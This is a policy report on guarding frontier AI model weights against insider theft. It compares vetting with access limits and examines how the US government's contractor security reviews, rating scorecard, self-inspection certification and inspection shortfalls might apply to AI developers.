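The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI developers' staff, security researchers and others, is drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level. Its *Personnel Screening* outlines two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the isolated systems that hold weights. One is a partnership in which the government investigates people and decides whether to clear them. The other is a private scheme with five sensitivity levels, which developers could run themselves. Developers would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone changed role or monitoring raised a concern.

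The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* sets vetting levels for staff according to their access, whereas Khawam and Schnabel are chiefly concerned with foreign employees and export law. The top two levels require interviews with the employee and referees. The Task Force also limits what vetted people can do. Even those at the highest level must work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and two people must approve critical operations on the models. These rules would have obstructed Snowden regardless of what his background investigators found.

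The SL5 Task Force calls its private vetting scheme the strongest feasible approximation of a government clearance, though in *Open questions* it asks whether private vetting can be sufficient at all. A company can interview referees and buy a credit report, but it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service.

### Vet 3,000 people, or cut 200 to 20?

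The example developer could vet all 3,000 employees and still let the same 200 read the weights, or it could cut the number who can read them to 20 and vet only those people.

Suppose that each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming willing to steal the weights in any year, and that vetting halves this chance. The table shows the chance that a developer has enough willing insiders to carry out the theft in a given year, first if one person can copy the file alone and then if the system requires two.

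| Who can read the weights | At least one willing insider | At least two willing insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **200 people, not vetted** | 18% | 1.7% |
| **200 people, vetted** | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| **20 people, not vetted** | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| **20 people, vetted** | 1.0% | 0.005% |

On these numbers, cutting access reduces risk far more than vetting does. Vetting would have to remove about 90 per cent of the risk to make 200 people as safe as 20 unvetted ones, and nothing in the record suggests that it does. A two-person rule for all 200 would reduce risk about as much as cutting access to 20, as long as neither person can trick the other or borrow a password.

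Vetting everyone would also take more time and harm more innocent people. If one investigator needs a week for a thorough check, 3,000 checks would take about 60 working years, while 20 would take less than half a year. If the process wrongly flagged 5 per cent of loyal employees, it would flag about 150 people in a group of 3,000 and one in a group of 20.

The most doubtful assumption is that the risk per person stays the same. A foreign intelligence service that learns who the 20 are can concentrate on them. If that made each of them ten times as likely to start working for it, cutting the group to 20 would no longer reduce the risk. This is a reason to vet the 20 thoroughly, keep their names private and require two of them to be involved whenever the weights are copied.

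The cut would also slow research. Some of the 180 people who lose access will study the model's internal workings or adjust its training, and they would have to submit their code to run on guarded machines and wait for the results. Whether a limit of 20 is workable depends on how much of that work the developer can do this way. An inspector could reasonably ask the developer to justify each person given access beyond those 20.

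The list of 20 has to include everyone who can grant themselves access. Snowden and Teixeira both got their documents through technical jobs, and a list of researchers would have missed them. At the example developer, the list should include the administrators who manage permissions, and the landlord's technicians at the rented data centre if they can reach the servers. It should also include any AI agent that can read the file, although no vetting questionnaire applies to AI agents.

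The developer should therefore cut access first, then vet the 20 people who keep it as closely as the law allows. The other 2,980 employees need basic identity and criminal record checks, because someone who can't read the weights can still hide a recorder or alter code that will later run alongside the weights.

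## How the government reviews and rates a cleared contractor

The government clears companies and people mostly based on who they are. To check how a cleared company handles the secrets it holds, DCSA carries out a security review and gives the company one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company must take part in the review to keep its clearance. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) sets out the procedure. It is a manual for officials, separate from the NISPOM, which binds the companies.

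### From notice to exit briefing

Suppose a contractor writes classified reports on a military radar's performance and keeps them in safes and on a network that the government has approved for classified work. DCSA should first review the company within 15 months of clearing it, and every 12 months after that. The normal interval is 18 months for companies that store nothing classified and have no foreign ownership to manage. DCSA can review a company earlier or later depending on risk.

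An ordinary review gives the company time to prepare. The Air Force, which reviews some contractors on its own bases, asks them for information at least 60 days ahead, according to the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026). The request covers cleared employees, current contracts, computer systems and stored documents. DCSA also carries out short-notice reviews with 24 to 72 hours' warning, according to its *Security Review*. It gives priority to companies "with indicators", presumably signs of trouble.

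The review starts with an entrance briefing and usually ends within 30 days. The reviewer, a DCSA official called an industrial security representative, first checks that the company has fixed the faults found in its last review. She also looks for changes since then, such as a new owner or a senior manager without a clearance.

The officials' manual tells reviewers to concentrate on interviews with cleared employees and on the computers that process classified information. At the radar contractor, the reviewer might ask an engineer how he sends a classified report to a colleague, and what he would do if a stranger at a conference asked about the radar. His answers may differ from the written procedure, and she could not discover that from the company's documents alone.

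Since September 2021, reviewers have also followed pieces of classified work through the company from start to finish, as DCSA explained when it introduced the method. For each process, they identify the suppliers, inputs, steps, outputs and customers. The radar report begins as test data from a military agency. Engineers analyse the data on the classified network, an editor prints a draft, someone locks the draft in a safe, and a courier takes the final version to the agency. At each step, the reviewer can ask who handles the material, whether they need it and what happens to leftover copies. This can expose gaps between departments that each follow their own rules, such as a leftover draft that the editor thinks the engineers destroyed.

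The inspector cannot examine every computer in equal depth, so the manual directs her to systems that the company has modified or has itself approved using powers delegated by DCSA. She also checks that subcontractors have clearances, that the company reports worrying information about its cleared staff, and that it has done its required annual self-inspection. She then compares the company's defences with what DCSA knows about who is trying to steal the company's work.

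At the exit briefing, the reviewer gives the rating to the facility security officer and, if available, the senior management official. The security officer also receives a written list of vulnerabilities. Within 30 days, the senior official receives a formal letter from the head of the DCSA field office. This means the official, who controls the security budget, hears about the problems from the government as well as from a subordinate.

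### How DCSA grades faults

The rating depends heavily on how the reviewer classifies each fault. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the radar contractor |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrative finding** | A breach of the NISPOM that nobody could exploit to reach classified information | A training record has no date |
| **Vulnerability** | A breach of the NISPOM that someone could exploit to reach classified information | See the next two rows |
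| **Serious vulnerability** | Classified information is in danger of loss or compromise | An employee leaves a safe unlocked overnight |
| **Critical vulnerability** | Classified information is in imminent danger, or the company has already lost or exposed it | A classified report is on the ordinary email server |

A serious vulnerability is isolated if it is a single lapse in a process that otherwise works, and systemic if the process is missing or the company does not follow it. One unlocked safe is probably an isolated vulnerability, but if several offices leave safes open because nobody is assigned to check them, the vulnerability is systemic.

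A company is in general conformity if the review finds no critical vulnerabilities, no systemic vulnerabilities and no "serious security issues", a separate category of problems for which a company can lose its clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, 99 per cent of facilities are in general conformity. A company can have any number of isolated serious vulnerabilities and still qualify, although a large number would presumably lead the reviewer to suspect a systemic vulnerability.

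### The scorecard

DCSA has used a numerical scorecard since 1 October 2024. According to its *Introduction to the Security Rating Score* (2024), a company in general conformity starts with 100 points and can earn up to 60 more by meeting 20 "gold standard" criteria.

| Category | Criteria | Points for each | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NISPOM effectiveness** | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| **Management support** | 5 | 5 | 25 |
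| **Security awareness** | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Security community** (cooperation with others who work in security) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A score of 100 to 130 is satisfactory, 131 to 150 is commendable and 151 to 160 is superior. The reviewer awards either all the points for a criterion or none, and does not deduct points for an unmet criterion.

In DCSA's worked example, a company meets three criteria for NISPOM effectiveness, four for management support, three for awareness and three for community. It earns 15 + 20 + 3 + 3 = 41 points, which gives it a score of 141 and a commendable rating.

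A company with too many isolated serious vulnerabilities can score at most 130. The limit is zero for a company that stores nothing classified, one for a company that stores classified material, and two for a company that also processes it on a computer system. If the company in the example were over its limit, its score would drop from 141 to 130 and its rating would be satisfactory.

Because the radar contractor has a classified network, it could have two isolated serious vulnerabilities and still score high enough for a superior rating. DCSA presumably allows this because a complicated operation will have a few lapses even if its managers are good. But it also means a contractor can get the top rating even if classified information was in danger in two places when the reviewer came.

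DCSA does not assess a company against the 20 criteria if the company is not in general conformity. Instead, DCSA officials agree on a rating by comparing the company's faults with the manual, and the rating determines the score, which is 90 for satisfactory, 70 for marginal and 50 for unsatisfactory. A company can therefore have a systemic or critical vulnerability and still be rated satisfactory.

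Before October 2024, DCSA rated each category separately, and the company's overall rating was the lowest of the four, according to a briefing from DCSA (2021). Good marks for management could not make up for poor marks elsewhere, but under the new rule they can. A company that met none of the criteria for NISPOM effectiveness but all the others would now score 135, which is commendable. That combination is unlikely, since well-managed companies tend to keep their procedures in order, but under the old rule such a company could not have been rated commendable. The old rule was arguably closer to how thefts happen, because a thief needs only one weak point.

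DCSA developed the new method with representatives of the companies it inspects, tried it on data from 40 reviews, and described the change as a response to industry feedback on how the ratings worked. This approach had advantages, since the criteria and the guidance on meeting them are public, and a company can download the scoring tool and calculate its own score before the reviewer arrives. But the companies that helped write the test have an interest in making it one they can pass.

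There is no public sign that DCSA changed the scoring in 2025 or 2026. When the Air Force reissued the officials' manual in March 2026, it reprinted the definitions of the ratings word for word. The Defense Department told GAO in August 2026 that it would update the manual's timelines for risk-based reviews over the following year. That update concerns when DCSA visits a company, and nothing in GAO's description suggests that it would affect the score.

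### What follows each rating

| Rating | Score | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superior** | 151–160 | The company has consistently and fully applied the NISPOM, with sustained support from management | The next review comes at the normal time |
| **Commendable** | 131–150 | The company has fully applied the NISPOM, with strong support from management | The next review comes at the normal time |
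| **Satisfactory** | 100–130, or 90 without general conformity | The company broadly meets the basic requirements but may have vulnerabilities to correct | The company corrects the faults, and the next review comes at the normal time |
| **Marginal** | 70 | A serious vulnerability could eventually expose classified information if the company leaves it uncorrected | DCSA returns within 120 days and tells the company's government customers |
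| **Unsatisfactory** | 50 | The company has lost, or is about to lose, its ability to protect classified information | DCSA warns the customers before it issues the rating, and returns within 30 days |

On the return visit, called a compliance review, DCSA checks whether the company has made the corrections and whether they work. If a company rated marginal has not done enough, DCSA schedules another visit within 30 days and can lower the rating to unsatisfactory. If a company rated unsatisfactory refuses to correct its faults, or has shown repeatedly that it cannot protect classified information, DCSA may invalidate or revoke its clearance.

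A contractor's government customers can act before its clearance is revoked. The Defense Security Service, now DCSA, noted that agencies told of a bad rating may suspend or end the company's classified work (DSS 2016). For a contractor that depends on this work, that is probably a more immediate threat than revocation.

### What a rating tells a customer

DCSA automatically tells agencies about marginal and unsatisfactory ratings, along with the reasons and the timetable for fixing the problems, but it shares better ratings only if they ask. An agency that hears nothing can infer that DCSA did not rate its contractor marginal or unsatisfactory at the last review, but it may not know when that review took place.

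Companies rated "satisfactory" can be in very different conditions. Two companies might both score 130. One might have no vulnerabilities and only half of the gold standard points. The other might have earned all 60 points and lost 30 of them to the cap because its staff left three safes open. The second is better run, but its customers' secrets have been in more danger. A third satisfactory company might have scored 90 after a systemic failure. A customer that wants to know whether its documents are safe should therefore ask for the list of vulnerabilities and an account of what the company has done about each.

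The rating also applies to the company's security as a whole, so the radar contractor could earn a commendable rating for how it runs most of its contracts even if one small project handled its documents badly.

The public gets less information. DCSA publishes its criteria and some totals. The officials' manual includes procedures for reporting a company's rating to the company, its headquarters and its government customers, but none for publishing it. An outsider would normally learn the rating only if the company announced it, and companies with bad ratings have little reason to do so.

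### Why almost everyone passes

At least 99 per cent of facilities are rated satisfactory or better, because 99 per cent are in general conformity. Some of the others may also be rated satisfactory, since DCSA can give that rating to a company that is not in general conformity. In 2016, DSS already described marginal and unsatisfactory ratings as infrequent.

One explanation for the failure rate of 1 per cent or less is that the contractors have good security. The government screened them before they received any secrets, they inspect themselves every year, and they could lose their customers if they get a bad rating. Many store nothing classified and so have fewer ways to fail. A company that fixes its faults in the weeks before a review is more secure when the reviewer arrives. On this view, the low failure rate shows that the threat of inspection leads contractors to keep their security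 in order.

The other explanation is that the reviews are easy to pass. Companies know the criteria and usually the date. Reviewers are supposed to work with the company to solve problems, which is a good way to improve security but may make them reluctant to fail a company they have been helping. A company can also have several isolated serious vulnerabilities and still be rated satisfactory.

The higher ratings may also be easier to earn than their definitions suggest. The officials' manual defines a commendable company as "exemplary" compared with others of similar size and complexity, and calls satisfactory the most common rating. But the scorecard uses fixed criteria and doesn't compare companies, so any number of them can reach the 131 points needed for a commendable rating.

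Violations also occur at companies that pass. DCSA documented 815 violations in fiscal year 2025, and nearly 60 per cent were data spills, in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system, as Collins reports in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026). If about 1 per cent of that year's roughly 4,600 reviews ended in non-conformity, only about 46 companies failed to conform, and they are unlikely to account for most of the violations. Reviewers were not necessarily too lenient, because even a well-run company will sometimes have a spill, and DCSA rewards companies that report one promptly.

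Both explanations are probably partly true, but the published totals don't show how much each contributes. Comparing short-notice reviews with ordinary ones would help. If companies of similar risk did much worse with 24 hours' warning than with two months', the ordinary ratings would mostly reflect preparation. DCSA could also send a second team to a random sample of companies, without telling it the first team's rating, to see how often the two teams agreed.

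Until someone publishes such a comparison, a customer can conclude only that the reviewer found none of the gravest faults in a company that passed. The scorecard separates satisfactory companies from better ones largely by how well they are managed. It almost never shows whether a company can protect secrets, which is what a customer most needs to know.

### Reviewing the example developer

Much of the visit itself would work at the example developer. An inspector could trace the weight file from the machines that train the model, through the teams that test and compress it, to the three data centres that run it. At each step she could ask who can copy the file and what copies remain. She could interview some of the 200 people who can read the file, and focus on servers the developer has changed since the last visit.

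The scoring would be hard to apply to model weights, because DCSA counts something as a vulnerability only if it breaches the NISPOM, and no equivalent manual exists for weights. If no rule limits how fast data can leave a server, for example, the inspector could not record a fast internet connection as a vulnerability. With no rules to break, the developer would be in general conformity by default and start with 100 points.

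The five criteria for NISPOM effectiveness have the same difficulty to different degrees.

| Criterion | What carries over to weights | What a rulebook would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt reports of violations, and timely correction of faults** | The duty to report and correct | Which events count, such as a copy outside the approved servers, and how soon the developer must report them |
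| **Security staff who fully perform their duties** | The need for named people with clear responsibilities | A list of those duties |
| **Written procedures for every applicable requirement** | The check that staff follow what the company has written | The requirements themselves |
| **Effective self-inspections** | The practice of looking for faults and correcting them | A standard to inspect against |
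| **Continuous monitoring of threats, faults and changes in operations** | Nearly everything | A definition of the files and systems to monitor |

The criteria for management support, awareness and community would need little rewriting. An inspector can judge whether senior managers pay for security, whether staff recognise a suspicious approach and whether the company shares warnings with others, even if nobody has decided how many people may read the weights. Those three categories are worth 35 points, so the developer could score 135 and receive a commendable rating before anyone had written a rule on how to guard weights. If a government adopted the scorecard before writing those rules, good ratings would be reassuring but provide very little evidence that the weights were well guarded.

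DCSA's allowance for serious vulnerabilities should not carry over to the AI developer. The radar contractor's secrets are spread over many documents, so one unlocked safe exposes only some of them. The developer's most valuable secret is a single 2-terabyte file, and anyone who copies it once has all of it. Under DCSA's limits, the developer could have two isolated faults that each exposed the full file and still be rated superior. A better rule would fail the developer for any fault, even an isolated one, that let one person or one intruder take the whole file.

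Ratings of how well AI developers protect their weights would also need fixed criteria, because there are too few frontier developers for a meaningful comparison among companies of similar size and complexity. DCSA could test its scorecard on 40 reviews, but an AI inspectorate would have fewer than 40 frontier developers to review. It could practise on developers of less capable models or on cloud providers, or run trial reviews whose ratings did not count.

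Inspections of AI developers would need faster follow-up and some immediate protection. When DCSA rates a contractor marginal, agencies can stop sending it secrets during the 120 days before the return visit. AI developers make their own weights, so agencies can't withhold them, and an inspector who found a dangerous copy would need some way to make the developer take it offline that day.

The rating would also have to reach people who would act on it. DCSA's ratings matter because government customers act on them, but most of the example developer's customers are members of the public, who would never see a confidential rating. Publishing a bad rating immediately would help thieves pick a target. The inspectorate could instead publish it after the return visit, once the developer had corrected the faults or missed the deadline.

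## Self-inspection and the senior official's signature

eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the part of the NISPOM on running a security programme, requires contractors to carry out a formal self-inspection at least once a year, between DCSA's reviews. It must cover the company's classified work, information and computer systems, its programme against insider threats, and the general state of its security. If employees write new documents based on classified ones, the inspection must also check the markings on a sample of the new documents.

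The company then writes a report on what it found and how it dealt with each problem, and keeps the report until after the next government review. Every year the senior management official (SMO), usually the chief executive, must certify four things to the government in writing:

- The self-inspection took place.
- The other key managers received a briefing on the results.
- The company took appropriate corrective action.
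- Management fully supports the security programme.

None of these means that the company's secrets are safe, or even that the company follows the NISPOM. An SMO could truthfully sign after an inspection that found 30 faults, if the company had dealt with them appropriately. DCSA receives the certification each year, but the rule lets the company keep the report on its premises until a reviewer asks for it.

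### How the duty reached the top of the company

The duty used to be looser. The rule quoted in the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2013) required self-inspections "at intervals consistent with risk management principles", which left the timing largely to the company. DSS, DCSA's predecessor, looked favourably on contractors that sent in their results before a government assessment.

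In May 2016 the Defense Department began to require a yearly certification, according to a newsletter for contractors (DSS, 2016). DSS's *ISL 2016-02* (2016), a letter explaining the change, said that companies must make their reports available at the next government assessment. Every contractor now had to write a report, but DSS stopped listing early disclosure of the results as a way to improve a rating, so contractors had less reason to send their reports in before the inspectors came.

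The 2016 rule required the signature of "a senior management official", which could mean any of several people. The current rule, which took effect on 24 February 2021 according to DVIDS's *NISPOM rule series 3 senior management officials*, requires the senior management official (SMO) to sign personally. Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a law firm's note, explains that SMOs could previously hand responsibility for the security programme to another employee but no longer can.

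The SMO can still delegate the work. The facility security officer, whom the SMO appoints in writing, can inspect the safes, interview the staff and write the report. But the SMO must stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations, take account of classified threat reports, and remain accountable for how the facility is run, including for any serious security lapse.

### What a self-inspection involves

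DCSA's *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021) is a guide without legal force. It contains 234 questions, of which 88 are in checklists that apply to every cleared company. The others apply only to some companies, such as those that store classified material or run classified computer systems. The security officer answers yes, no or not applicable, and each "no" becomes a finding that the company must resolve.

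To prepare, the security officer reads DCSA's last review, the current contracts and the company's recent press releases, and finds out who might be trying to steal the company's technology. The handbook advises telling managers and employees about the inspection in advance. The officer then interviews staff, spot-checks documents and tests equipment such as alarms. Afterwards, the officer gives staff feedback and writes the formal report, and the SMO signs the certification.

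The handbook suggests interview questions for employees with and without clearances. The table paraphrases some of them and adds what a worrying answer might reveal.

| Who answers | Question | What the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee without a clearance** | Have you ever heard people discussing classified information? | Staff talk about secrets outside the approved rooms |
| **Employee without a clearance** | Have you ever come into possession of classified material, and how? | Documents have left the places where they belong |
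| **Cleared employee** | Who else can open the safe you use? | People have kept access they no longer need |
| **Cleared employee** | Has anyone ever approached you for classified information? | An approach that nobody reported |
| **Cleared employee** | What would you do if you committed a security violation? | Staff don't know how to report a mistake, or are afraid to |

Employees without clearances are useful to interview because they should never have seen anything classified. The handbook also suggests talking to the receptionist and mail room staff, who might notice a package or visitor that the engineers would overlook.

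It recommends asking cleared employees to demonstrate their work as well as describe it. At the radar contractor, the security officer could ask an engineer to show what he does before opening a classified file. If he props open the door of the secure room because the lock is slow, she will see it even if he might not think to mention it.

An obvious weakness of the method is that the security officer inspects a programme she runs. On the checklist, she must also say whether the SMO is fully informed and has kept accountability for the facility. The SMO appointed her and will hear the results, so answering "no" could be awkward. Under the NISPOM, one person may also hold more than one of the official security posts, depending on the size and complexity of the company's security operations. In a very small company, the same person may therefore inspect the programme and certify the inspection.

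### What the signature adds

An SMO who takes the duty seriously will want to know what the inspection found before signing. If the radar contractor's security officer has asked three times for new locks, she can ask again at the yearly certification, when the SMO, who must sign it, has a personal reason to listen.

The signature also helps the next government reviewer, who can compare the company's report with what she finds. Suppose she discovers that staff in several offices leave safes open overnight. If the report mentions the problem and the company did nothing about it, the SMO's statement about corrective action was false. If the report doesn't mention it, the self-inspection was probably superficial.

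A false certification could also have legal consequences. Knowingly and wilfully telling the federal government a material falsehood is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An SMO who honestly believed a careless report would probably not be guilty. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. But the government would have to show that the certification was material to payment. A contractor could argue that it was not, since the certification goes to DCSA and the contract is often with another agency.

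A more likely sanction might be the loss of the SMO's clearance. Adjudicators consider dishonesty when they decide whether someone can keep a clearance, and a company needs a cleared SMO to stay eligible for classified work. An AI developer's chief executive who held no clearance could not be sanctioned this way.

Blank Rome reports that DCSA is "signaling" that it will hold SMOs accountable, but the firm names none whom the agency has punished. A case outside the NISP shows that a false self-assessment can be costly. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had given itself a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for protecting unclassified defence information. Its own consultant later put the score at -142. The company took almost a year to correct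 its entry in the government's system, and had received a subpoena by then. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, which suggests that a false certification is most likely to be exposed when someone inside the company knows the truth and has a reason to report it.

### Can a company grade itself?

One objection to self-inspection is that the company assesses its own compliance, which had already proved unreliable under the health privacy rules and in defence contractors' cybersecurity. The senior management official (SMO) also has an incentive to certify a failing programme as healthy.

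Defenders of the system can reply that nobody has to take the certification on trust, because DCSA will eventually check it. On this view, self-inspection finds ordinary faults early, and the later review gives the company a reason to inspect itself honestly. A good security officer also knows the building, the staff and the shortcuts they take far better than an inspector who visits for a few days.

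The evidence gives the objection some support. DCSA briefings from 2023 and 2025 list self-inspection failures among common or rising findings. Companies skipped the inspection, did it badly, or failed to document or certify it properly. k4i's *815 Security Violations, 1,032 Open Vulnerabilities*, which relays GAO's figures, reports that "procedures" was the largest category of open vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2025, at 22.4 per cent. That category presumably matches the part of the NISPOM that contains the self-inspection duty, but that part also covers insider threats and written procedures, so the figure can't show how often self-inspection was the problem.

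k4i also relays a more telling finding from DCSA's own analysis, that officials find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. The companies should have been inspecting themselves during the delay. If they were as good at finding and fixing faults as DCSA is, a late review would make little difference. The companies DCSA reaches late may differ from those it reaches on time, but the finding suggests that self-inspection misses a good deal.

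This does not show that self-inspection is useless, because we cannot know how many faults companies would have without it. But the defenders' reply depends on the government inspecting on schedule, and GAO found that DCSA carries out less than 40 per cent of its required inspections. A company that expects no government inspection for years has less reason to inspect itself carefully.

### A certification for the example developer

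An AI developer could copy the NISP's four statements almost word for word, but the government would learn little about the weights from them. A set of specific claims that the chief executive would be embarrassed to get wrong would be better. The table outlines such a set, with invented figures. "Outsider" here means a government inspector who can enter the sites and read the records, because a member of the public could test almost none of the claims.

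| What the chief executive certifies | Could an outsider disprove it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| **"Our staff inspected all three data centres between 1 and 20 March."** | Yes | Check entry logs and interview the people on duty |
| **"On 20 March, the 200 people on the attached list could read the weights, and nobody else could."** | Yes | Compare the list with the servers' permissions, including those of administrators and the landlord's technicians |
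| **"No copy of the weight file exists outside the three data centres."** | Yes, but only by finding a copy | Search other servers, backups and laptops |
| **"Nobody can copy the file without a second person's approval."** | Yes | Ask an authorised employee to try it under supervision |
| **"The inspection found 12 faults. We have repaired ten and will repair the other two by 30 June."** | Yes | Examine the repairs, and return in July |
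| **"I briefed the board on the results on 2 April."** | Yes | Read the minutes and ask the directors |
| **"I know of no theft of the weights."** | Rarely | Find a message in which someone told the chief executive of a theft |
| **"Management fully supports the security programme."** | Hardly ever | Almost any company can point to some support |

A nervous public would most like to hear the last two statements, but they are the least useful, because the chief executive may sign them in good faith without knowing of a theft. It would be more useful for her to certify what the company did to look for one, such as examining every outgoing transfer of more than 100 gigabytes. An inspector could then repeat part of the search.

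The statement about support could likewise include figures. If the security team asked for $40 million and received $25 million, the certification should include both amounts and list what the team had to leave out. The chief executive may have had good reasons to refuse the rest, but she would have to put the refusal in writing.

The statement about stray copies is worth including even though nobody can fully verify it, because a sensible chief executive would order a search before signing, and her staff might find a forgotten backup before a thief did. Inspectors could borrow the handbook's method and ask employees who have no access to the weights whether they have ever come across a copy. They could also ask one of the 200 to show how he would move the file to a new server.

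Some of the NISP's arrangements would need to be stricter. The developer should send the full report to the inspectorate with the certification, so that officials can decide which sites to visit first. It should also keep its reports for perhaps ten years. If it discarded each report after the next government review, people investigating an old theft might never learn whether the developer had known about the weakness the thieves used.

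The inspectors should come from outside the team that guards the weights. They could belong to the company's internal audit department and report to the board, with engineers on loan to help them read the server settings. At a rented data centre, the chief executive can't vouch for staff and locks she doesn't control, so the landlord's senior manager should sign for those.

A yearly inspection may also be too infrequent, because a developer might release several models in a year, each with a new weight file, new copies and new people who need access. The chief executive could sign once a year, and the company could do a shorter check of the access list and stored copies each time it finishes training a model whose weights it intends to keep private.

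## How much is inspected, and what was stolen anyway

Self-inspection works best when a government reviewer will check the result. In an audit that ran from October 2024 to April 2026, GAO examined how often DCSA's reviewers visit. It analysed DCSA's data on money, staff and reviews for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. In April and May 2025 it held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of the regional workforce. Each of the four regions had one group of reviewers, one of cybersecurity and counterintelligence specialists, and one of managers.

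GAO studied the inspectorate and did not test any contractor's defences. When GAO attributes a view to all 12 groups, it means that at least one person in each group expressed it. The participants also had an interest in the outcome, since most wanted more colleagues.

### What DCSA did and found

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. The table shows its work on industrial security over five years.

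| Fiscal year | Security reviews | Staff | Staff in the field | Spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 49 | 400 | 319 | $109.4 |
| **2022** | 2,775 | 412 | 310 | $103.7 |
| **2023** | 3,618 | 394 | 294 | $102.8 |
| **2024** | 4,692 | 403 | 293 | $139.0 |
| **2025** | 4,634 | 479 | 329 | $163.2 |

The number of reviews was low in 2021 and 2022 because the pandemic led DCSA to monitor many companies remotely instead. Between 2024 and 2025, staff grew by 19 per cent and spending by 17 per cent, but the number of reviews fell slightly. More than half of the 76 new staff went to headquarters, partly for a separate duty to vet the ownership of defence contractors. Some of the money paid for a new database, because the current one is slow, often fails and can't show trends.

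The 815 security violations were all open at some point in fiscal year 2025. About 480 (58.9 per cent) were data spills. The next most common types were improper storage (11.5 per cent), unauthorised access or disclosure (6.5 per cent), physical loss (6.3 per cent) and improper physical transfer (5.6 per cent), according to the accessible version of GAO's study.

Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, so the total depends on whether they notice and report their mistakes. Emailing a classified report to the wrong network leaves a trace that a colleague may spot, but a spy who copies the same report with valid permissions may leave nothing for the company to report. A rise in violations next year could mean either worse security or better reporting.

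DCSA's own staff find the vulnerabilities. At the end of September 2025, 1,032 were open:

| Category | Open vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedures** | 231 | 22.4% |
| **Security training and briefings** | 204 | 19.8% |
| **Decisions about who may have access** | 162 | 15.7% |
| **Reporting to the government** | 137 | 13.3% |
| **Security of information systems** | 111 | 10.8% |
| **All others** | 187 | 18.1% |

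The category closest to hacking ranks only fifth. That could mean classified computers are well secured, or that reviewers find missing briefings more easily than network weaknesses. The total also leaves out faults that companies had already corrected, so it can't show how many faults a typical review finds.

### How often a reviewer comes

DCSA carried out 0.37 reviews per facility in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, it would review the average facility every 2.7 years.

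In fiscal year 2023, about a third of DCSA's 12,519 facilities were due for review every 12 months and the rest every 18 months, so the agency had to complete 9,611 reviews that year. That is about one review per facility every 16 months, and the actual interval in 2025 was about twice as long. DCSA completed 38 per cent of the required reviews in 2023 and, if the requirement has not changed since, 48 per cent in 2025.

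Some facilities wait much longer than the average because DCSA scores each one on 17 indicators of risk and uses the scores to prioritize reviews. If it reviewed every facility on the 12-month interval on time, that would take about 4,170 reviews a year and leave fewer than 500 for the other 8,330 facilities, each of which would wait about 18 years. DCSA does not prioritize that strictly, but in its guidance for 2024 it lists Secret-level facilities that go more than three years without a review as a key risk.

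DCSA also has contact with companies outside reviews. One focus group participant said that the vast majority of their visits had other purposes, such as giving advice, and that these visits were where staff were "truly managing risk". So a company that has gone three years without a review may still have seen an official in that time.

### The staff DCSA asked for

In June 2023, DCSA's director told the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security that the agency had the resources for required oversight of "only about 25-30 percent of the cleared industrial base". The largest of his three plans for reducing the risk would have added 436 people: 230 reviewers, 164 specialists in classified computer systems and 42 managers. That would have more than doubled DCSA's field workforce, which was 294 people that year.

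By September 2025, the under secretary's office had not carried out any of the plans. Its officials told GAO that DCSA's memorandum did not tie the request closely enough to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act on it. DCSA said it had been unable to hire the people, though GAO does not describe a formal refusal.

The office was instead considering longer intervals between reviews and a larger role for the armed services. If every facility were due for a review every 32 months, DCSA would already meet its target without doing more reviews. Longer intervals may be reasonable for a company that stores nothing classified, but somebody should make that choice openly and accept the risk. GAO recommended a plan for dealing with the staff shortage, and the department agreed.

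DCSA has also turned to remote oversight. Its National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, founded in 2019, is responsible for about 5,000 facilities that keep nothing classified on site and have no foreign ownership to manage. In June 2025 the center had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff. It planned to increase its remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 the next year, with the help of eight people borrowed from the regions.

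All 12 focus groups criticised the centre. Participants said it had too few staff, answered companies slowly and did little to reduce risk, and one described the facilities it oversees as "a mess". These critics work in a different part of DCSA and have to fix problems the centre leaves behind, so they may judge it harshly. But the centre's leaders agreed that it was understaffed and said they found it hard to measure whether its work made a difference.

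Participants in eight groups said that visits were essential for finding breaches of the rules. One said that when staff returned to company sites after the pandemic, they found a great many jobs undone, including software updates. In a remote review, the example developer could send a perfect access list for its main servers and omit a forgotten copy of the weights on a test machine. An AI inspectorate would still find remote reviews tempting, because a developer can easily send its access lists and logs.

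### Does delay make security worse?

DCSA officials say the risk from a late review compounds, with 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year of delay. Taken literally, this would turn two vulnerabilities into between 4.5 and 12.5 after two years.

Delay probably does some harm, as participants in ten of the focus groups said, but their claim does not come from a controlled comparison. DCSA chooses which reviews to postpone, so the figures understate the effect of delay if it postpones the safest companies, and overstate it if it postpones complicated sites that need a big team, because those sites would have more faults anyway.

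A late review also covers a longer period, so a company that skips its annual training every year will have missed it once after one year and three times after three, without any change in its habits. GAO relays the claim from officials and does not describe the sample or any adjustment for differences between companies. DCSA was short of staff, so it also had an interest in showing that delay is harmful.

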